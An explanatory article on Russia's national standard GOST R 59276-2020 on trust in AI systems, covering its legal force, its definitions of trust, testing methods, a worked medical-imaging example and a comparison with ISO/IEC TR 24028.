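# GOST R 59276-2020, Russia's national standard on trust in AI systems

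## What is GOST R 59276-2020, and what force does it have?

GOST R 59276-2020 is a Russian national standard on trust in artificial intelligence systems. Its full title translates as "Artificial intelligence systems. Methods for ensuring trust. General provisions". It defines trust in an AI system and classifies both the factors that affect that trust over the system's life cycle and the methods for ensuring it. GOST is short for the Russian for "state standard", R marks a standard of the Russian Federation, and 2020 is the year of approval. The standard is voluntary by default, but a company that advertises its product as conforming to it is then legally required to conform. A voluntary Russian standard can also become binding in a few other ways.

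### How a Russian standard comes about

Federal Law No. 162-FZ of 29 June 2015 sets the rules for national standards. *О стандартизации в Российской Федерации* (Стандартинформ, 2021) gives the law's text as amended to the end of 2020. Under that law, a national standard, or GOST R, is a document for general use that sets out characteristics, rules and principles for some object. The object may be a product, a process, a terminology or a test method, so a standard can consist mostly of definitions and classifications.

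GOST R 59276-2020 is a full national standard and has no expiry date of the kind that applies to a preliminary national standard (PNST, from the Russian initials). A PNST lasts at most three years, so that users can gain experience with it. Before it expires, a technical committee reviews how it has worked in practice and proposes either a full national standard or cancellation.

Rosstandart, the Federal Agency for Technical Regulation and Metrology, approves, amends and cancels national standards and sets the date when each takes effect. It also sets up the technical committees and represents Russia in international standards bodies. According to *Глава Росстандарта Шалаев* (2026), a Российская газета interview with the agency's head, Anton Shalaev, Russia had approved more than 700 new or updated national standards that year by mid-August, on subjects from red caviar to toys with AI in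 them. Shalaev said that in AI the agency standardizes methods of testing, not the technologies themselves. That description fits GOST R 59276-2020 only loosely, because the standard deals mainly with concepts.

The law calls whoever drafts a standard the developer, which is often a company or a research institute. The developer notifies the technical committee responsible for the field, and Rosstandart posts the notice online. The notice must identify where the draft departs from the corresponding international standards, because these are the default basis for Russian ones. Public discussion then runs for at least sixty days. The developer must keep the comments, record how it handled them and revise the draft. The committee then has up to ninety days to examine the text, and it can recommend approval as a national standard only by consensus. If the members cannot agree, they can still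 recommend rejection, or approval as a PNST. Rosstandart makes the final decision within thirty days. A full GOST R therefore has the committee's agreement, at least on paper.

RST's *Standardization Council meeting of Rosstandart* (2020) reports that since 2020 the committees have also had supervisors to ensure that they follow GOST R 1.1-2020, a standard on committees.

GOST R 59276-2020 is also a normative reference in Росстандарт's *ПНСТ 836-2023* (2023), a preliminary standard on AI and functional safety that expires on 1 January 2027. This means that an engineer needs GOST R 59276-2020 to apply the safety standard.

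### Technical Committee 164

A technical committee brings together companies, research institutes, associations and state bodies to draft and review standards in one field. The one for AI is Technical Committee No. 164, "Artificial Intelligence" (TC 164, or ТК 164 in Russian). Rosstandart created it by Order No. 1732 of 25 July 2019, and it first met on 6 August. The slides from that meeting, ТК 164's *Технический комитет по стандартизации ТК164 «Искусственный интеллект»* (2019), name Sergey Garbuk of the Higher School of Economics (HSE), a Moscow university, as chair. The venture investment company RVK ran the secretariat. According to Хохлов's *О деятельности ПК 02 «Данные» ТК 164 и планах на 2020-2021 годы*, the working group on big data alone had 32 experts from 15 organisations before Rosstandart made it a subcommittee in August 2020.

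TC 164 also acts as Russia's permanent national body, with a vote, in SC 42, the joint subcommittee on AI of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The two organizations' joint committee on information technology decided to create SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok in October 2017. A national committee in this role is usually called a mirror committee. In 2019, TC 164 set up working groups on foundational standards, big data and applications to match those in SC 42, but its counterpart to SC 42's group on "Trustworthiness" was called "Quality of AI systems". That name fits the standard that followed, which ties trust to confirmation of a system's quality.

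The ТК 164 slides also explain why trust was among the committee's first subjects. They list lack of trust first among the obstacles to AI caused by gaps in technical regulation. AI systems had no guaranteed quality, their decision logic was opaque, and an attacker could fool them with specially built inputs, so organisations limited their use in critical work.

In October 2019 the President of the Russian Federation approved the country's AI strategy to 2030, *Национальная стратегия развития искусственного интеллекта на период до 2030 года*, and gave the government until 15 December to draw up a federal project on AI. The decree also called for funding in each federal budget drafted from 2020 to 2030. The committee is slightly older than the strategy behind most of its work. By the end of 2020 Rosstandart had approved a programme of 217 AI standards, according to ICT.Moscow's *Rosstandart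 approved eight artificial intelligence standards* (2021), a summary of a report by the TASS news agency.

### Developer, date and present status

The standard on trust was already in the work plan at the committee's first meeting. The plan assigned three documents to a "certification institute", all due in December 2020: one on ways of ensuring trust in systems with AI, one classifying intelligent data-processing technologies, and one on interactive technical manuals that use AI and augmented reality. Three Russian standards with consecutive numbers match these documents, and GOST R 59276-2020 is the one on trust.

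The catalogue entry for the classification standard, Росстандарт's *ГОСТ Р 59277-2020* (2020), lists two developers, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute of Certification (VNIIS) and a company called TVportal, and says the standard took effect on 1 March 2021. The standard on manuals, Росстандарт's *ГОСТ Р 59278-2020* (2020), took effect the same day. GOST R 59276-2020, numbered just before them, very probably did too, and VNIIS very probably wrote it, alone or with a partner. Both points are inferences from the plan and the neighbouring standards, which don't indicate the number of the order that approved GOST R 59276-2020.

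The evidence that the standard is still in force is also indirect, though fairly good. In July 2024, the rules of an AI certification scheme run by HSE (2024) listed GOST R 59276-2020 among the documents they are based on. The preliminary standard on functional safety, which includes it as a normative reference, runs to the end of 2026. Rosstandart can replace or cancel a national standard at any time, but there is no sign that it has done so here.

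### What the standard covers, and what it leaves out

The standard covers the creation and operation of AI systems that solve specific practical tasks. It excludes "strong" or "general" AI.

The exclusion probably mattered little in 2020. The AI applications TC 164 considered in its slides were ones that a specification can describe, such as medical diagnosis, driverless transport and X-ray baggage screening. TC 164 proposed judging such a system against a qualified human operator. Testers give both the same data and compare the results, and the system is certified if its performance meets the requirement.

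A general-purpose language model fits this scheme badly. The same model may draft contracts and debug software, so there is no single operator to compare it with and no single set of test data. Whether the standard excludes such a model depends on what "general" means. If it is a synonym for "strong", the exclusion covers machines that match people across the whole range of intellectual work, and whether today's models count depends on how capable they are. If it means "not built for any one task", the exclusion covers every general-purpose model, regardless of capability. No source establishes which reading is right for language models.

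A workable interpretation would probably distinguish a model from the products built on it. For example, a hospital system that uses a language model to summarise patient records performs a specific practical task, and nothing in the stated scope excludes the system as a whole. It is much harder to argue that the scope covers the underlying model, which anyone can use for any purpose. Rosstandart can issue official explanations of how to apply national standards, so it could confirm or reject this interpretation if asked.

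### Is compliance voluntary?

Article 26 of Law 162-FZ makes the use of national standards voluntary unless other Russian legislation provides otherwise, and it applies equally to domestic and foreign products. Any force that a standard like GOST R 59276-2020 has comes from the exceptions to this rule.

A national standard becomes compulsory for a company that publicly states that its product conforms to it. The same happens if the company prints the standard's number on the label or in the operating manual, or uses the mark of the national standardization system. But if the standard mainly defines and classifies, it contains few requirements that a vendor could breach, so a customer has few grounds for a claim in court.

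The state can make a standard binding on others by citing it in a legal act. Under Article 27, the act must give the standard's name and number, the dates of its approval and entry into force, and the relevant clauses. Rosstandart must publish a list of the standards cited in legal acts and warn the government at least a year before changing or cancelling one of them. Separate government rules govern standards for defence products, state secrets and nuclear safety, where compliance can be compulsory from the start. The defence rules could plausibly apply to AI, since the ТК 164 slides list the state armaments programme among the programmes the committee meant to work with. There is no evidence that Russia has used those rules for GOST R 59276-2020.

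More commonly, a standard becomes binding through a contract. If a buyer writes GOST R 59276-2020 into a contract, the seller must comply with it, whatever its status elsewhere. Law 162-FZ lists state and municipal purchasing among the areas where standards should be used, which encourages public buyers to cite standards but does not require them to cite this one. Separate procurement legislation or the terms of a particular tender could still make it mandatory.

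Certification under the HSE scheme, called Intellometrika, is also voluntary. The rules forbid anyone to compel applicants, and a certificate cannot replace any mandatory approval. The scheme can certify an AI product or service against standards, the scheme's own documents or the terms of a contract. However, one of its declared aims is to build the evidence and methods for future technical regulations on AI, which, unlike standards, are compulsory in Russia. The scheme's designers evidently expected binding rules and wanted the voluntary checks to serve as a trial run.

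Russia legislated on AI in 2026, with no visible effect on the standard. In July it adopted Federal Law No. 243-FZ on supporting the development of AI technologies. According to Открытые системы's *Мандат вместо пароля* (2026), the law contains almost nothing for companies that already use AI agents, and the requirements for agents are taking shape elsewhere. In August the Ministry of Digital Development had a draft decree on AI safety ready, with an estimate of its cost to AI developers and the owners of online services, according to CNews' *Россиян спасут от опасного ИИ Ozon и Wildberries* (2026). The draft was not binding, and no known law, decree or procurement rule made GOST R 59276-2020 compulsory for AI developers in general in 2026. If a legal act cites the standard, its number should appear on Rosstandart's public list.

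## How does the standard define trust, and what does it say produces it?

GOST R 59276-2020 defines trust as confidence that an AI system can perform its tasks with the required quality. Producing that confidence requires confirming the quality, and the thinking behind TC 164's work relies mainly on testing to do this. Testing is limited because a system can pass on one set of data and fail on another.

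### Who trusts, and what they are confident of

Andrei Chechulin's slides *От угроз к доверию* ("From threats to trust") reproduce the standard's two key definitions word for word. Chechulin heads a digital forensics centre at the Russian Academy of Sciences in St Petersburg and uses the slides to propose a state register of trusted AI technologies. He also confirms that the standard took effect on 1 March 2021.

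Clause 3.3 defines trust in an AI system as the consumer's confidence that the system can perform its assigned tasks with the required quality. The definition also includes the confidence of the bodies that regulate AI, "where necessary", and of other interested parties. Clause 3.4 defines a trusted AI system as one that the consumer and, where necessary, the regulators trust.

Clause 3.4 omits the other interested parties, so a face recognition system in a metro station could count as trusted once the metro operator and any relevant regulator were confident in it, regardless of what passengers thought. The drafters may just have shortened the phrase, but the literal reading matters to people affected by the decisions of a system they didn't buy.

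This confidence applies only to particular tasks. Under this definition, a hospital that trusts a program to find lung nodules has no reason to trust it to find fractures.

Clause 3.3 does not require the confidence to be justified. Under this clause alone, a vendor could create trust through advertising, and a reliable system that nobody had heard of would not be trusted. The standard links trust to confirmation of quality, which is meant to close this gap. But it still defines trust as an attitude people hold, whereas the ISO/IEC term "trustworthiness" describes an ability of the system.

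A presidential decree of February 2024, which Chechulin also quotes, defines "trusted AI technologies" by the technologies' own properties. For example, they must meet safety standards, and their developers must have taken non-discrimination into account. If a bank is fully confident in a credit-scoring system that predicts defaults well but discriminates, the system could be trusted under the standard but not under the decree.

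### What "required quality" takes in

Quality is the only criterion in the definition. Its most obvious component is functional correctness, the degree to which a system gives the right results on the task it was built for. Other properties that people associate with trustworthy AI count only if someone has made them part of the required quality. These include robustness, the ability to keep performing when inputs or conditions change, and explainability, which lets people understand what led a system to a result. A bank that has to give customers reasons for refusing a loan would require explainability, while an airport might accept a baggage scanner that finds weapons reliably but can't explain its results.

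This makes the definition flexible, but it leaves much to whoever sets the requirement. Buyers can get some help from *ПНСТ 842-2023* (2023), a preliminary standard based on ISO/IEC 25059 and valid until 1 January 2027. It provides a quality model for AI systems, a structured set of characteristics that buyers can use to write requirements.

Different people also need different assurances about the same system. Andrey Ignatiev (2024) of HSE, in slides on TC 164's work for a meeting at Moscow State University, sorted the threats that arise when an AI system does not function correctly by who has a stake in each:

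| Threat | People who create or use the system | Third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to life, health or the environment | Consumers, developers and suppliers: their own safety, extra demands from regulators | Society and regulators: safety of the public and the environment |
| Harm to information security | None | Society and regulators: personal data, protection from destructive psychological influence |
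| Breach of ethical and other "soft law" norms | None | Society: whether the system is socially acceptable |
| Uncertain product characteristics with no direct effect on safety | Consumers: whether the system suits its purpose. Developers and suppliers: competitiveness | None |

The last row is the closest to the standard's definition. A buyer wants to know whether the product works, and good test results show this directly. Threats to life and to information security involve regulators, whose confidence counts under both clauses "where necessary". Ethical norms have the weakest link to the definition, because only society as a whole has a stake in them. Under clause 3.4, a system that breached those norms could still be trusted unless the breach reduced a buyer's or regulator's confidence.

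One of the empty cells is doubtful, because the people who use a system surely have a stake in information security too. A hospital, for example, would have a serious problem of its own if its diagnostic system leaked patient records.

### What affects trust over the life cycle

Chechulin only outlines the standard's classification of factors, but his own list of threats gives a good idea of what can go wrong at each stage of the life cycle. He cites the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and divides the life cycle into planning and data preparation, development, testing, operation and updating. He arranges the threats by component (data, models and software), though most clearly belong to one stage.

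During data preparation, developers may choose a training sample that is out of date or does not suit the task. The data may be biased, so that the system's errors affect one group of patients, for example, more than others. An attacker may also poison the data by adding false examples. Most of these problems concern how representative the data is. Chechulin rates representativeness highest when a data set fully and evenly covers every scenario expected in operation, and lowest when it does not match the task or has large gaps.

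During development, the threats include a vulnerable architecture, an untrusted software library and malicious code hidden in a model. During testing, someone may use tests that do not fit the task, or swap or leak the test data. A developer who has seen leaked test data can train the system on it, and the test score then overstates how well the system will do on new cases.

Once the system is in operation, attackers can overload it or feed it adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. False data can enter during retraining, and a faulty update can lower the system's quality, so a test result from before an update is weak evidence about the system after it.

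Many of these threats concern the data rather than the program. Kobrinskii (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence technologies*, also separates trust in knowledge and data from trust in models. This is useful because a buyer can inspect a program thoroughly and still learn little about whether its training data resembled the buyer's own.

### Methods for securing trust

Ignatiev's slides divide the requirements in Russia's set of AI standards into three groups, which cover the hardware, software and algorithms used to build trusted AI systems, the data used to build them, and uniform procedures for assessing the quality of applied systems. The assessment procedures matter most for a definition of trust based on confidence in quality, because good components and data make a good system more likely but don't show a buyer how well the finished system does its job.

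Chechulin has proposed one way to turn such assessments into a number. He scores data sets, models and software from 0 to 2 on criteria such as the owner's record, openness, compliance with regulations and resistance to attack. A system's overall score, from 0 to 6, is

$$T = 3\,(w_d D + w_m M + w_s S),$$

where $D$, $M$ and $S$ are the lowest scores among the system's data sets, models and software, and the weights add up to 1. Systems that score 6 could work in critical settings such as medical diagnosis without restrictions, while those that score 1 or 2 should stay out of products.

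One problem with the proposal is that a model's mark for functional correctness depends on who tested it. The mark is 0 if only the developer tested the model, 1 if it passed a check at an automated test site, and 2 if a testing laboratory or certification body checked it. The model's accuracy affects the mark only through the pass level the testers set. The other problem is that strong models and software can make up for bad data. With equal weights, a system with a data score of 0 and full marks for its models and software gets 4 out of 6, which Chechulin classes as high trust. A minimum across all three scores would avoid this.

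### Garbuk's case for testing

Sergey Garbuk, TC 164's chair in 2019, argued for measurement as the basis of trust before the committee existed. *Intellimetry as a way to ensure AI trustworthiness* (Garbuk, 2018) starts from the problem of confirming that an AI system meets its requirements. He proposes a separate discipline, "Applied Intellimetry", for measuring the functionality and quality of intelligent systems, and sets out its basic concepts and problems. HSE's certification scheme, Intellometrika, has almost the same name.

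In *The features of using the concept of "trust" in the area of artificial intelligence* (2020), Garbuk argues that the meaning "trust" has acquired in the human sciences limits how far the word can apply to AI. He warns that people who ignore those limits may use "trustworthy" systems in critical tasks, with dangerous consequences.

This could happen because patients who trust a doctor usually assume that she will notice when a case is outside her competence and refer them to someone else. A classifier may not flag such a case, and can label an image unlike anything in its training data with as high a confidence score as usual. The standard, published in the same year as the paper, has a narrow definition that fits the paper's warning, since it mentions only tasks and quality, not good intentions or character. But the definition still relies on "confidence", which people can have for bad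 reasons.

If trust depends on measurement, the measurements have to be accurate. Garbuk, Shamina and Yashin (2024), in a paper on the metrology (the science of measurement) of AI testing, treat a test data set as a measuring instrument. The less representative the set, the larger the error in estimates of a system's performance. They propose several ways to model this error, using reference data sets, reference machine learning algorithms and assessments of how representative a test set is.

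A tester still has to decide which conditions the data should represent. For a camera system, these probably include lighting and weather but not the day of the week, and it isn't obvious when the list is complete. Garbuk's *Decomposition method of functional characteristics of artificial intelligence systems* (2025) proposes a classifier of elementary intellectual functions, modelled on the functional structure of human intelligence. Functions in the same class would share the same requirements for how much test conditions must vary. A tester would break a system's task into these functions and look up which environmental factors to vary for each.

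This would improve on leaving the choice to each vendor, because two laboratories testing similar products would vary the same factors. The comparison with human intelligence is doubtful, though. A radiologist can usually read images from a new scanner without much trouble, so a list based on human abilities might omit the scanner's model, even though a neural network's performance can depend heavily on it. Garbuk's warning about borrowing human concepts seems to apply to his own method, although testers could add factors known to cause problems for machines.

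### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for lung nodules on CT scans, and a hospital requires it to flag at least 90% of the scans that show one. The program passes the company's test on 1,000 scans from scanner A. But the hospital uses scanner B, which produces grainier images, and the program does much worse on 1,000 of the hospital's own scans.

| | Scanner A | Scanner B |
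|---|---|---|
| Scans with a nodule that the program flagged | 188 of 200 (94%) | 142 of 200 (71%) |
| Healthy scans that it cleared | 744 of 800 (93%) | 728 of 800 (91%) |
| Overall accuracy | 93.2% | 87.0% |

Overall accuracy falls by about six percentage points, which might not alarm anyone. But the number of missed nodules rises from 12 to 58.

The factor that failed is the representativeness of the data, because the company's test left out a change of equipment. The code is the same in both places, and nobody has attacked it. Testing more scans from scanner A would not have helped, since even 10,000 would still have given a result near 94%. In metrological terms, the company's test set was a measuring instrument with an error of 23 percentage points for this hospital.

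A test on both scanners would have caught the problem, but only if the testers reported the results separately. Suppose they had used 900 scans from scanner A and 100 from scanner B, with nodules on a fifth of the scans from each. The program might then have flagged 169 of 180 nodule scans from A and 14 of 20 from B. Together that is 183 of 200, or 91.5%, so the program passes. The result for scanner B alone is 70%. With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 48% to 85%, but even its upper end is below the required 90%. The company could then retrain the program on images from scanner B, or sell it for use with scanner A only.

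### When the data change

The example is a mild case of a general objection. In *On Trusted AI Platforms*, Namiot, Ilyushin and Pilipenko start from trusted computing, an older field in which a computer runs only approved applications and protects them from interference. Trust in that field means confidence that the applications work as they did in testing. They argue that this is not enough for machine learning, because an application can run as intended, without interference, and still give untrustworthy results when the data change and the patterns it learned in training no longer apply. They call this problem, together with deliberate attacks, the main obstacle to using machine learning in critical applications.

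The objection leaves the standard's definition intact. Clause 3.3 concerns whether a system can perform its tasks with the required quality, and the nodule program can't do so on scanner B. A hospital that trusted it there would be mistaken about the program, and the definition allows for such mistakes. The objection is stronger against the evidence for trust. A certificate records how a system performed on certain data at a certain time, but the buyer wants to know how it will perform on other data later. Namiot and Ilyushin add in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Platforms* that machine learning systems in principle give non-deterministic results, so repeating the same test may give a different result.

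In *Methods for Evaluating the Quality of Computer Vision Systems*, Sharova and Garbuk (2026) accept that high accuracy does not guarantee quality in use when the data, the imaging conditions or the preparation of the images change. They find the same for a high AUC, a common measure of how well a classifier separates positive cases from negative ones. To address this, they identify the "significant operating factors", the conditions of use that affect test results. These include the type of data, the equipment, the scenarios of use and how users work with the system.

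A second paper by the same pair, *Комплексная динамическая оценка качества систем компьютерного зрения* (2026), extends the method to systems already in use. Testers choose a representative list of operating factors and measure qualities such as accuracy, robustness to changes in the data, transparency and trust, effects on users and organisations, and economic efficiency. They convert the measurements to a common scale, weight them by importance and combine them into a single quality index, Q, between 0 and 1. They track Q over time to see whether the system is getting worse.

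This largely answers the objection for a narrow vision system in a familiar setting. Hospitals know that scanners differ, so testers can try the program on several models before anyone relies on it. Monitoring can also pick up gradual changes that no one tested for, such as an ageing detector or a different mix of patients.

However, monitoring accuracy requires knowing the right answers. A hospital may learn of a missed nodule only months later, when the patient comes back with symptoms. Until then, it has to estimate accuracy from a sample of scans that doctors have reread. Rereading costs money, and the sample may be too small to reveal a problem with one machine.

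A single index can also hide a serious failure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Q is a weighted average in which the detection rate counts for 40% and the other measures, which all stay at 0.9, count for 60%. If the detection rate falls from 0.94 to 0.71, Q falls only from about 0.92 to 0.82. A hospital that had set its alarm to go off below 0.8 would get no warning. It would do better to set a separate minimum for each measure that affects safety.

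Including trust in the index is also circular, because the standard treats trust as confidence in a system's quality, while the index counts trust as part of that quality. If testers measure trust by asking users how much they trust the system, a popular system will score higher for being popular, even though testing should correct that kind of unearned confidence.

The method is weakest against changes that nobody thought to list. For example, a new image-compression setting might ruin the results before anyone recognised it as an operating factor, and monitoring would reveal the problem only after the system had made mistakes on real patients. Deliberate attacks are even harder to handle, because operating factors describe how conditions vary in ordinary use, while an attacker searches for inputs that the testers left out. A few successful attacks among thousands of routine cases would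 also barely change Q.

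## How does it compare with ISO/IEC work on trustworthiness?

The nearest international counterpart to GOST R 59276-2020 is ISO/IEC TR 24028, a technical report that SC 42 published in May 2020, about ten months before the Russian standard took effect. Both documents use "trust" for people's confidence in a system, and TR 24028 also uses "trustworthiness" for an ability of the system. The Russian standard is an independent text, not a translation, but Russia has since adopted ISO/IEC documents on robustness, quality, terminology and transparency.

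### A survey that sets no levels

ISO/IEC TR 24028 is a technical report, so it provides information rather than requirements. According to ISO (2020), it surveys ways to establish trust in AI systems, the threats and engineering mistakes that can undermine that trust, and ways to assess properties such as accuracy and safety. It does not cover levels of trustworthiness, so a laboratory could not use it to grade a product.

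India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A note gives examples of its characteristics: reliability, availability, resilience, security, privacy, safety, accountability, transparency, integrity, authenticity, quality and usability. Which characteristics apply depends on the product and its context.

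| | GOST R 59276-2020 | ISO/IEC TR 24028 |
|---|---|---|
| Central term | Trust, a confidence that people have | Trustworthiness, an ability that a system has |
| Whose view counts | Consumers and, where necessary, regulators; other interested parties count towards "trust" but not towards a "trusted system" | Anyone who affects a decision or activity, is affected by it, or believes they are |
| Place of quality | The only criterion | One of twelve example characteristics |
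| Type of document | National standard that defines and classifies | Technical report that surveys |
| "Strong" or "general" AI | Excluded | No exclusion in the scope |

### Confidence against ability

Having two terms makes it possible to describe a mismatch between a system and its reputation. For example, a hospital may trust an untrustworthy diagnostic program or refuse to trust a trustworthy one. Both Russian definitions describe people's confidence in a system, not whether the system deserves it. This matters for Garbuk's warning about applying the human meaning of trust to machines. A clause in TR 24028 covers a related danger, the misapplication of AI systems that show realistic human behaviour.

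The word "verifiable" also makes evidence part of the definition. TR 24028 distinguishes two ways of providing it. Verification confirms with objective evidence that a system meets its specified requirements, while validation confirms that it meets the requirements for a particular intended use. If its specification mentioned only scanner A, the lung-nodule program described earlier could pass verification but would fail validation at the hospital with scanner B.

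The international definition has its own weakness, since expectations can be low, vague or contradictory. If everyone expects a translation program to make frequent mistakes, it can meet their expectations and still be bad. Passengers may expect a metro station not to identify them, while the operator expects its cameras to recognise every wanted person. The definition offers no way to choose between them. "Required quality" is easier to work with, because a buyer can write a figure into a contract and a laboratory can test whether the system meets it.

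### Security, privacy and fairness

TR 24028 treats security, privacy and bias separately from ordinary performance. Its security clauses cover data poisoning, adversarial attacks, model stealing and threats to hardware. Its privacy clauses cover the collection of personal data, its use in modelling, and queries to the finished model, since a model's answers can reveal something about the people in its training data.

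These subjects fit less easily into a definition based on a system's tasks. If a thief copies the nodule program, or the program leaks patient records, the hospital's copy still finds nodules as well as before. Both failures count under the Russian definition only if the required quality covers them.

Fairness is less prominent in TR 24028 than one might expect. It is missing from the twelve examples, although the report has one clause on bias and another on ways to reduce it. The report covers fairness more through its broad definition of a stakeholder. People whom a bank refuses a loan are stakeholders in its credit-scoring system, so if they reasonably expect equal treatment and don't get it, the system falls short, even if the bank and its regulator are satisfied.

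The two approaches are closer on testing. Azerbaijan also adopted TR 24028 unchanged, and the contents list of its edition, AZSTAND's *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2024), includes comparison with human intelligence among the methods for validating and verifying software. This resembles TC 164's proposal to judge a system against a qualified operator, but TR 24028 also lists formal methods, empirical testing, simulation and field trials.

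The report also divides explanations given after the fact into causal ones (how the system works), epistemic ones (how we know that it works) and justificatory ones (on what grounds it works). A bank explaining a refusal would probably need the justificatory kind. The epistemic kind is closest to the Russian idea of trust, because test results are a way of knowing that a system works.

### Is the Russian standard a version of TR 24028?

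The clause numbers show that GOST R 59276-2020 is not an identical adoption of ISO/IEC TR 24028. Clauses 3.3 and 3.4 of TR 24028 define "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence", and the Indian and Azerbaijani editions keep that numbering. In the Russian standard, the same clauses define trust and a trusted AI system. Russian versions of international documents also normally include the original's number in their full designation, as in GOST R 70462.1-2022/ISO/IEC TR 24029-1-2021, but no known designation of GOST R 59276-2020 includes such a number.

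The Russian standard could have borrowed from ISO/IEC TR 24028. TC 164 had planned its standard by August 2019, before TR 24028 was published, but it could presumably see the drafts as Russia's voting body in SC 42. It is unconfirmed whether the Russian standard's bibliography cites TR 24028.

ISO/IEC 25010:2011, a general quality model for software, is a more likely source for the definition of trust than TR 24028, which takes its own definition from that model. ISO/IEC 25010 defines trust as the degree to which a user or other stakeholder is confident that a system will behave as intended. Russia already had a national version of the model, GOST R ISO/IEC 25010-2015. The definition in GOST R 59276-2020 has the same structure, based on the confidence of a consumer and other interested parties in a system, but it adds regulators and replaces intended behaviour with required quality.

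The replacement helps buyers, because a developer may intend a system to do less than the buyer needs. A baggage scanner designed to find 60% of weapons behaves as intended when it misses the other 40%, but an airport that requires 95% has no reason to trust it. The older definition has the advantage of making trust a matter of degree, so an airport can be fairly confident in a scanner without being certain.

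### What robustness and transparency standards add

Documents that Russia has since taken over from SC 42 help buyers decide what quality to require. One of them concerns robustness. Rosstandart's *Информационные технологии (ИТ). Интеллект искусственный. Оценка робастности нейронных сетей. Часть 1. Обзор* (2022), or GOST R 70462.1-2022, is the Russian version of ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, an overview of how to assess the robustness of neural networks. Its bibliography ranges from statistical measures of accuracy to work on formal verification, which proves mathematically that a network has some property. A typical proof concerns a single input $x$ and shows that

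$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $f$ is the network's answer, $x'$ is any altered version of the input, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any one pixel. If the proof succeeds, no alteration within that limit can change the answer, even one an attacker chose carefully. Ordinary testing can't establish this because there are far too many altered images to try.

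However, the proof covers only small changes to the inputs that someone has checked. Suppose it allows each pixel of a scan to change by 2 grey levels, but the grain from scanner B changes many pixels by 10. The proof gives the hospital no assurance about scanner B. A field trial would be more useful for new equipment like this, though a buyer worried about attackers still needs the proof. The bibliography includes trials of automated border control at Stansted Airport in Britain and of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease in clinics.

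A more recent, separate standard, GOST R 72515-2026, covers transparency. It took effect on 1 May 2026, according to the Institute of the Information Society's *National standard GOST R 72515-2026, prepared by Volgograd State University and IIS* (2026). The university and the institute prepared it from their own translation of ISO/IEC 12792:2025. It treats transparency as the ability of stakeholders to obtain adequate information about a system, and it groups that information under context, system, model and data set.

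For the nodule program, the entry on data would be the most useful. If the company disclosed that every test scan came from scanner A, the hospital could see the problem before buying. One stated aim of the standard is to increase trust, but good disclosure should sometimes reduce it, as it would here. The standard also aims to provide common terms and a basis for later, more specific standards. Common terms make disclosures easier to compare, but they don't oblige a vendor to disclose anything.

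### Two vocabularies

GOST R 71476-2024 is the Russian version of ISO/IEC 22989:2022, SC 42's standard on AI concepts and terminology. According to Rosstandart's catalogue, it took effect on 1 January 2025 and is a basis for drafting other standards. The Institute of the Information Society and a centre at Moscow State University developed it. Rosstandart also lists GOST R 71539-2024, a version of ISO/IEC 5338:2023 on the life cycle of AI systems, which took effect the same day.

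A shared vocabulary should help with the terms that GOST R 59276-2020 relies on, but "trustworthiness" is hard to translate into Russian. The usual word for trust, *доверие*, refers to an attitude. *Надёжность* usually means reliability, which is only one of the twelve characteristics in TR 24028. *Доверенность*, which looks closer, means a power of attorney in everyday Russian. The Azerbaijani translators faced a similar problem and chose a phrase that means roughly "justifying confidence", which distinguishes the property from the attitude.

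If a Russian standard used *доверие* for both trust and trustworthiness, a contract requiring *доверие* could refer to either the buyer's confidence or the system's ability. A separate word would avoid this ambiguity, although readers would still have to learn how the two concepts relate. It is unconfirmed which word GOST R 71476-2024 uses for trustworthiness, and therefore whether the AI vocabulary now has an official definition of *доверие* that conflicts with the 2020 one.

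Russia already has two official definitions of trust in the narrower sense. GOST R ISO/IEC 25010-2015 defines it for software in general, and GOST R 59276-2020 defines it for AI systems. The two definitions are compatible in most cases, but a contract that uses the word should state which standard's definition applies.

ISO (2022) lists two amendments in development to ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard, and Russia would have to adopt them separately to keep its version aligned.

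### The quality model is about to expire

PNST 842-2023, the Russian version of ISO/IEC 25059:2023, bears most directly on "required quality". According to ISO (2023), the model supplies terms for specifying and measuring the quality of an AI system, and a list of characteristics that people can use to check whether their stated requirements are complete. A hospital that had specified only a detection rate could use the list to decide what else it needed. It would still have to decide whether 90% was enough, because the model doesn't set target figures.

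The quality model, PNST 842-2023, is only loosely linked to the standard on trust. Rosstandart's list of its normative references includes the general software quality model and the robustness standard, but not GOST R 59276-2020. The list does include PNST 836-2023, the preliminary standard on functional safety, which refers to GOST R 59276-2020. A buyer who starts from the quality model could therefore use it without coming across the Russian definition of trust in AI.

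PNST 842-2023 reaches its three-year limit on 1 January 2027, and its catalogue entry lists no successor. TC 164 could propose making it a full national standard, but the international original, ISO/IEC 25059, is due for replacement. ISO has a 2026 draft of the new version, whose title uses the plural "quality models". ISO/IEC TS 25058, the companion guidance on using a quality model to evaluate AI systems, is also due for revision, according to ISO (2024).

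Russia can therefore either make the 2023 model permanent just as ISO replaces it or wait for the new edition and have a gap in the meantime. The gap would do limited harm at first, because buyers could still cite the international model in a contract or use the general software model of 2015, and the definition of trust in GOST R 59276-2020 would stay in force. But they would have no current Russian standard listing the characteristics to consider when deciding what quality an AI system needs.

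## Which later Russian standards build on it?

At least three later documents list GOST R 59276-2020 as a normative reference: a preliminary standard on functional safety, a national standard on testing medical image software, and a draft on the ethics of AI in healthcare (its adoption is unconfirmed). Many other Russian AI standards cover testing, data or risk without citing it.

A normative reference to GOST R 59276-2020 is better evidence that a later standard builds on it than a shared theme is, since almost any AI standard has something to do with trust. The reference means the developer decided that readers need the document, but it doesn't show which clauses they need it for.

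### Functional safety

PNST 836-2023 concerns functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a protective function working when needed, such as the mechanism that stops a factory press when a hand gets too close. According to Rosstandart's catalogue, the standard covers AI used within a protective function (for example, a camera system that recognises the hand), conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions.

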